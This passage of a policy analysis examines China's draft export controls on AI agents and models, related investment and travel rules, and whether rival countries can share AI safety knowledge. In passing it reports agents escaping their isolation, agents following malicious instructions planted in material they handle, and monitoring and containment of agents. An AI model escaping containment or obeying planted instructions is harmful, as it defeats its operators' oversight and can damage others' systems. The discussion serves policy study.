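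Some of these limits are low. Manus's typical task already took about 50 tool calls in 2025, although several calls may belong to one subtask. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its subtasks is also not very reliable. If its failures are independent and it never retries, its chance of getting through 20 subtasks without a failure is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An agent that fails on seven out of eight long jobs could therefore need an export licence. The limit of 60 agents was closer to what the best products offered, but in January 2026 Moonshot was already advertising a system with up to 100 agents.

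The percentages are a bigger problem because, like any benchmark score, they depend on the model inside the harness and on which tasks a company tests. Exporters must decide for themselves whether a technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers to reporters in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A company that usually picks easy tasks to impress customers would have a reason to pick hard ones for its export paperwork. Unless the ministries name a standard test, officials will find it hard to prove such a company wrong.

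### Agents for defence and government

The draft would prohibit the export of agents designed specially or mainly for highly sensitive uses, such as defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure, which includes the computer systems behind power grids and banks. The ban would apply only to agents that also reach the limits in entry 266505X.

The ministry gave security reasons for the AI entries as a group but did not explain this one separately. A plausible reason is that an agent built for a power grid contains a good deal of information about the grid that would show an attacker where to start. Its standing instructions describe how operators respond to a fault, its tool connections show which systems it can reach, and its permission checks show which actions need a person's approval.

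But that reason would apply equally to a weaker agent, since one that plans only 15 steps ahead could reveal as much about an army's network as one that plans 20. The performance limit makes more sense if the ministries also want to keep China's best military agents from rivals. They may be relying on secrecy laws to protect the weaker ones.

The words "specially or mainly" also exclude general-purpose products. If Tencent sold the same office agent to a ministry and to thousands of shops, its export would probably not be prohibited, though it might still be restricted.

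### The limit of two trillion parameters

The draft has separate tests for large models. It would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive class of data for national security and the economy, and restrict the export of those trained on important data, the next class down. It would also restrict the export of a model's core technology if the model has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

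*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the parameter limit. South Reviews adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the limit matters most for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The other two models have open versions.

Parameters are easy to count, so a company can tell whether its model exceeds the limit. But parameter count is a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, fewer than the limit, yet South Reviews places it in the world's top ten. The ranking test would cover such a model if it were closed. A model's rank also depends on what everyone else releases, so a Chinese model could stop needing a licence because American companies had overtaken it. The ministries have not said publicly whose ranking they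 would use.

The Chinese draft sets almost the same computing limit as the abandoned American control on closed model weights, but it covers a model's core technology and has a separate entry for agents. A company that builds a harness around a rented model could ignore the American control but would have to check its harness against the Chinese limits.

### Using a model and receiving its technology

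The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under this test, it allows foreigners to keep using Chinese models over the internet through an app, a website, online software or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model. The ministry also excluded from its restrictions small versions of a model that run on a customer's own device.

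If a developer installed a restricted Chinese model on a foreign bank's own servers, the bank would be receiving the technology, so the developer would need a licence. The developer could get an automatic licence if it instead put the model on its own cloud abroad (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). The ministry says automatic licences let companies export almost as soon as they report. These licences would also be available for joint research using foreign resources and for work on international standards (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

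The ministry's answer on internet access concerns restricted models, so it gives no assurance about prohibited ones. The ministry did not mention agents, but a hosted agent should be treated the same way as a hosted model, since the customer sends a request and gets a result without receiving the harness.

Washington took nearly the opposite approach in June 2026. Lutnick's order treated foreign use of a hosted model as an export but did not cover harnesses. Under the Chinese draft, a hospital in Lyon could keep querying a Chinese model but might have to wait for a licence before receiving a good Chinese agent's harness.

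China's line is much easier to follow because a developer knows when it is handing over code and does not need to check its customers' passports. The line also suits Chinese companies, which have won foreign customers with low prices and improving models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But it does not stop a foreign company from distilling a Chinese model through an API, or a criminal from using one to plan an attack, so it would not have addressed Lutnick's worry about hostile use of the American models.

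The two countries also treat publication differently. Under the EAR, a company can usually free its own technology from control by publishing it. The Chinese draft exempts code and papers that are already public, but treats a new release of restricted technology as an export. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. That is a small burden for now, but officials would learn of each release and could later make the licences harder to get. A company could not get an automatic licence for a prohibited technology.

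### Registration before the catalogue changes

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out, including exports already under way that day. They must register before they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity acquire it or take control of its owner. MOFCOM can also order a company to register in other cases, much as BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence.

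The form covers who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. Registration is not a licence, and a company does not have to wait for approval. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks.

Ting Peng of BZW Law Firm, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expects the duty to affect investments, intellectual property deals and purchases of companies as well as ordinary technology sales. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics adds that an export control is usually not a ban.

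If the duty to register had existed in 2025, officials might have heard about Manus several months earlier. Its owners would have had to register when they moved its technology to Singapore that summer, before Meta made an offer, if the technology met one of the limits. Instead, the authorities began their inquiry after the sale.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version, so they could still change the limits on agents. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final text that July, which took effect the day it was published. At that pace, the AI entries would become law in the spring of 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until then.

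### The new rules on outbound investment

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation on outbound investment in June 2026, which took effect on 1 July. It has 34 articles and binds all government departments, according to *China's new regulation on outbound investment takes effect* (Ma, 2026). Much of it is about protecting Chinese investors from foreign trade barriers, but it also deals with the technology they take abroad.

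Jennings (2026), citing the law firm Charltons, reports that Chinese investors abroad must not use technology or data "subject to prohibitions" without authorisation, including through staff transfers and training. The regulation thus applies to some of the tacit knowledge that is hardest to control. For example, a Beijing AI agent company that opened an office in Singapore and sent two senior engineers to teach the local staff could break the rules without sending any files, if the engineers taught a prohibited technology.

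The rule covers investors, so it would not normally apply to an engineer who resigned and independently found a job in Singapore. It would also be hard to enforce. Officials can check who flew to Singapore and for how long, but they would need a witness or a recording to show what the engineers taught there.

The NDRC released revised measures on outbound investment on 22 October, the same day that the US Treasury proposed to ban American investment in Chinese AI companies. The measures took effect on 1 December and replaced rules from 2017. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) says they cover individual residents as well as companies and improve the reporting of large reinvestments abroad. China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026) describes wider duties to report, file and seek approval.

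The new measures' inclusion of individuals could matter for start-ups. The 2017 rules did not apply to Chinese residents who invested abroad directly, so a founder could put her own money into a new Singapore company without involving the NDRC. The new measures may give officials a chance to ask about her plans before she moves her code and team. Officials will learn less from a founder who already lives abroad.

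### Limits on travel and foreign money

No published rule appears to stop AI engineers as a group from leaving China. But China's exit and entry law lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the departure could harm national security or interests. They can use this power against one person without publishing a list of restricted jobs.

The remaining evidence comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. In 2026, news outlets reported that two Manus founders could not leave the country. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and do not show how many people are affected. The Manus reports are the best supported because they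 are consistent with a public investigation.

Controls like these can hold back know-how that an export licence cannot, since a person who stays in Beijing cannot work beside engineers in California. Like the China Initiative, they can also drive researchers away. A researcher who expects to lose her passport once she becomes important enough may prefer to start her career abroad.

China's published rules on foreign investment mostly concern control of a company. The security review can block a foreign takeover, and the registration duty applies when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign entity. An American fund that bought 5% of a Beijing AI agent company without special rights would probably trigger neither.

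Officials have discussed going further. In April, they were considering whether to require approval for American investment. Reuters also reported talks in July about limiting funding for AI start-ups and making leaks of private AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The October draft contained none of these measures.

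OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials were consulting companies the same month on how to keep promising start-ups from Western buyers and whether to limit foreign downloads of model weights. The draft was milder on weights, allowing developers to release them with an automatic licence. This difference is a reason to treat reports of such discussions with caution, though officials could return to any of these ideas.

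### Pellworth in Beijing

Suppose Pellworth were a Beijing company with the same forty engineers, the same security agent and a model rented from a Chinese lab. The limits on parameters and training would not concern it, because the lab owns the model, but the entry on agents probably would. To repair a security hole, its agent must find the flaw, reproduce it, write a fix and run a long series of tests, which could easily take more than 20 subtasks.

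Two other entries in the draft fit Pellworth even better. One would restrict AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, which is the company's main business, and the other would prohibit AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The prohibition might cover Pellworth's module that writes working attacks, even though the company uses it only to prove that a flaw is real. Chinese security companies would have good reason to ask for exemptions like those in the Wassenaar control on intrusion software.

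| What the company wants to do | Beijing Pellworth, if the draft becomes law | San Francisco Pellworth today |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to its hosted agent abroad | Probably no licence | Normally no licence |
| Send its harness to an ordinary company in the other country | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Install its harness on a foreign customer's servers | Probably a licence | Usually no licence |
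| Publish the harness | Automatic licence, except for any prohibited part | No licence for ordinary code |
| Let a foreign engineer read ordinary code in the office | Normally no licence | Usually no licence |
| Sell the whole company to a foreign buyer | Licence and perhaps a security review | CFIUS can review the sale |

The table leaves out the attack module. In San Francisco, a Chinese engineer on a work visa could probably see it under an exception. In Beijing, Pellworth could show it to an American engineer in the office unless it also counted as a military or dual-use item. Sending it to him after he went home could be illegal.

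Pellworth's 5,000 deliberately broken programs are also hard to classify under the Chinese draft, because none of its limits on agents describes a set of training environments. Officials could argue that the set is part of the technology for finding vulnerabilities and therefore restricted. Pellworth could reply that it is only data. Until the ministries decide, a careful company would register before selling the set abroad.

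An engineer who left Beijing Pellworth for a job in San Francisco would not need a licence to take his general skill with him. He could break the law by explaining a restricted technique to his new colleagues, but officials in Beijing would be unlikely to find out. If they thought he knew too much, they would have to prevent him from leaving China.

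## Safety knowledge between rival countries

If that engineer left Beijing for San Francisco, he would take two kinds of knowledge that people call safety-relevant: how to make an agent break into a computer, and how to stop an agent from breaking into computers it shouldn't. Chinese officials would have good reason to keep the break-in methods from a rival, but much less reason to withhold the containment methods, because an American agent that escapes human control can damage Chinese computers too.

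An agent's dangerous capabilities are the things it can do that would help an attacker, including break-in methods. Protective knowledge includes ways to contain agents, test models, monitor agents at work and train them to do what their operators intend, as well as reports of what went wrong. A government may want its rivals to have protective knowledge but not dangerous capabilities, but the same file often contains both.

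### Where protection and capability overlap

A safety team could use Pellworth's 5,000 broken programs to test whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need extra safeguards, but a developer could also use them to train a model to hack better.

Good testers also try to get the best performance from a model, since an attacker would do the same. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that the testers' methods can directly improve a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since added the instruction to their reasoning models' system prompts.

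Making an agent more reliable can make it safer, but it also makes the agent more useful to an army. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its subtasks, the limit in China's draft, finishes only about one in eight jobs that have 20 of them. Suppose safety researchers found a way to raise the success rate to 99%:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The agent would now finish about four long jobs in five, whether the job was booking hospital appointments or moving ammunition.

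A safety feature can have military value even if it doesn't make an agent more skilled. A reliable stop button doesn't help an agent plan, but a general may refuse to use an agent without one. A government that shared its stop button technology with a rival would make the rival's agents less likely to run out of control, but would also make the rival more likely to use them.

Some protective knowledge carries little of this risk. A report that an agent escaped because someone had connected a test computer to the internet would prompt other labs to check theirs. It would help an attacker only if it also gave the steps the agent took.

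### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways joint work on AI safety could harm a country. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than anyone else, reveal secrets about something other than AI (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give a partner the chance to do damage. They then assessed four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Judgement |
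|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner hides a back door in the checking tool | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push for rules that suit their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful | Harder |
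| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Test methods improve the rival's models or reveal secrets | Harder |

The risks also vary widely within each area. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share general testing software, such as AISI's Inspect, without much danger. They also see less risk in jointly testing a monitoring system than in jointly testing the model it monitors. An American and a Chinese team could therefore compare how well their monitoring systems catch an agent that copies files it shouldn't, without either team handing over its best agent.

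The ranking is based on expert judgement, not experiments, and it deliberately omits how much good each kind of cooperation would do. That is a serious gap, since a protocol is safe to share largely because it records what both sides already know. The physicists Collins studied could not build a laser from written sources alone, and a lab that has never contained a strong agent may not learn how from a list of agreed principles. It would learn more from detailed test methods and a visit from someone who has used them, but these are much riskier to provide.

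Later work has mostly looked for common ground. In May 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. They also thought competitors could share some of this work, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

### American help with nuclear weapon safety

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, and the United States shared basic designs with the Soviets. According to Bucknall and colleagues,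 who cite research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States could share them partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

Engineers later built the locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them fully would have revealed much more about the warhead. After the Cold War, American help was mostly with guarding, storing and transporting weapons and nuclear material.

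| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic designs of the locks | Details of its warheads |
| Russia, 1990s | Armoured blankets, safer rail cars, help with storage and unclassified talks on warhead safety | Classified warhead designs |
| China, 1990s | Methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | The locks |
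| Pakistan, from 2001 | Training, fences, detectors and other equipment | The locks |

The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on the programme in Pakistan and had withheld the locks partly because of legal limits. Pakistani officials also feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A Chinese lab could have the same worry about monitoring software from California.

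Some protective knowledge about agents is as simple as the early locks. For example, an American lab could explain in one sentence that its agent must ask a person before it touches any system outside its assignment. Containing a powerful model during training is more like the later locks, because the methods depend on how the lab's private systems work. Sharing safety knowledge about AI is also riskier in one respect, because making an agent more reliable makes it more capable, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The nuclear exchanges also involved a few governments that owned all the weapons, whereas dozens of companies build agents.

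### What an American lab may tell a Chinese one

Publishing is the easiest legal way to share protective knowledge, because published work is outside the US export rules. Anyone in Beijing can download Inspect or read a paper on monitoring agents. Pellworth could also usually e-mail its unpublished permission rules to an ordinary Chinese software company without a licence.

An American lab would need a licence to share even an EAR99 design note with Z.ai, because the company is on BIS's Entity List, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. The lab could more easily publish its containment methods for everyone, including criminals, than explain them privately to Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is also the Chinese model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of breaking into programs. The rule therefore makes it especially hard to help a developer whose agents badly need good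 containment.

Joint testing is even harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that testing an unreleased model's knowledge of hacking or of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. If the model's answers fall under ITAR, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A Chinese researcher could visit an American lab to discuss monitoring, but her hosts would have to keep her away from such tests.

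Americans can test many Chinese models without anyone's cooperation because the developers publish the weights. CAISI and AISI have done so repeatedly. Chinese testers have no such access to the best American models, whose weights are private.

BIS has already made exceptions for a similar problem. After it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers held back from standards meetings where Huawei was present, because anything they said might need a licence. BIS allowed such exchanges with Huawei in 2020 and with other listed companies in 2022, provided the technology is less sensitive and the participants intend to publish the standard. It also lets Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, but that permission doesn't cover Z.ai. Work on a common format for AI incident reports could probably use the standards exception, but a private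 briefing on how to monitor an agent probably couldn't.

Since September 2021, China has also forbidden people to give details of an unpublished security flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Telling the foundation was legal, but a Chinese lab that finds a flaw in an American agent now has good reason to go to the ministry first.

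### Signs of a chilling effect

People sometimes stop sharing things that the law allows them to share. In 2019 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, briefly barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The June 2026 order interrupted safety work because it made no exception for foreign employees who worked on the models' safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Nobody has published how many safety researchers were affected or how much work they put off. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so some of their work presumably continued.

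The longer-term effect may depend on whether researchers expect another order. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the companies objected. Fortune (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, who predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. No figures are available yet to test his prediction.

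Just Security recommends that labs vet people according to what they can access, and record their prompts and the model's outputs. Most employees would need only a basic check, while anyone who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would need a much more thorough one. Even under this system, it expects labs to exclude some Chinese nationals from certain weapons tests. For other controlled work, a lab would have to apply for a licence for each person and keep that person off the work while the application was pending. China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, so these restrictions would leave labs with fewer good people to find dangerous flaws.

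Allied testers have also had trouble getting access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although American testing bodies had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos 5. No public evidence shows that export rules, including the June order, caused either problem. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

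Academic cooperation seems to have held up better, at least until recently. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead. But their figures on safety papers leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show the effect of the newest controls. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

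### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give up an export control to receive a warning.

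The White House announced a deal on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The commitments are nearly the same, except that the American text refers to super intelligence and the Chinese text to AI. The next talks were due by the end of November.

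The U.S.-China AI talks due in November had still not taken place on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced an outcome since.

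Suppose one of the OpenAI models that escaped their isolation in July had reached a hospital network in Shanghai. A useful warning would include which computers the model had entered, when and how, so that the hospital could fix the flaw. But it would also show Beijing a flaw that might be exploitable elsewhere, and confirm that an American company had lost control of its model. A vaguer warning would be easier to send, but the hospital could do little with it. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the break-in was an accident.

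Mistrust could leave the channel unused. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on cyber security and crisis management, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. In the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Experience with other hotlines supports them. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

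An incident channel also transfers little know-how, which is partly why rivals can accept it. A Chinese lab could learn from it that an American agent had escaped, but not how to build a better sandbox. The dialogue might cover such methods, but three weeks after the summit China proposed export controls on agents, and six days later the US Treasury proposed its ban on investment in Chinese AI.

### Beijing's safety argument

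China's Ministry of Commerce says its proposed controls are partly about safety. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry says it wants AI to be "safe and controllable" and wants to stop technologies from getting out of control and spreading improperly. Its example of misuse is AI that generates and alters malicious code to attack critical systems.

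That is a reasonable argument for prohibiting exports of such attack tools, but a much weaker one for the entry on agents, which is based on how many subtasks, tools or other agents an agent can handle. An agent that asks permission before every risky step would need the same licence as one that never asks. If the licence covered the whole harness, a Chinese company might also have to wait for approval before giving a foreign customer better sandboxing and permission checks.

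The ministry's wording may also mislead Western readers. AI researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that operators can no longer stop a system. The ministry links losing control of technologies to their proliferation, so it seems to mean mainly that the technologies could reach the wrong people. Keeping technology away from those people could reduce misuse, but it wouldn't make an agent follow its owner's instructions.

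### Time for safety or less safe rivals

The best case for controls is that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and needs two months to fix a flaw in how it contains its agents. It can pause to fix the flaw and still be four months ahead. If leaks and copying cut its lead to two months, the same pause uses up the whole lead, and managers will be tempted to skip it. Slower progress may also be welcome in itself. Fortune reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thought some people worried about existential risk, perhaps including Anthropic's own staff, might like the June order for this reason.

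The argument works only if the lab uses its lead to work on safety, and competition at home makes that difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved ahead of the Chinese labs in April 2026. If either had paused for two months, it would have stayed ahead of the Chinese labs but risked falling behind the other.

Opponents of controls reply that capabilities spread anyway, through distillation, public code and the rival's own work, while protective knowledge spreads more slowly because customers rarely pay for it. On this view, controls would leave the rival with agents that are nearly as capable and much less safe. Some evidence is consistent with this. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling. CAISI is part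 of the US government and the models it tested are now old, but the difference was large.

The two sides disagree partly about why such agents are less safe. If Chinese developers don't know how to protect them, American controls on private exchange do real harm. If they know how but would rather use their limited computing power for other things, sharing more methods will change little. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks, which suggests at least one Chinese lab can add a safeguard when it wants to. But teaching a model to do less is fairly simple, and much easier than keeping a capable agent within its assignment over hundreds of steps. BIS could learn something about the cause by letting American labs explain their containment methods to Z.ai. AISI could then test whether the next GLM model was harder to hijack.
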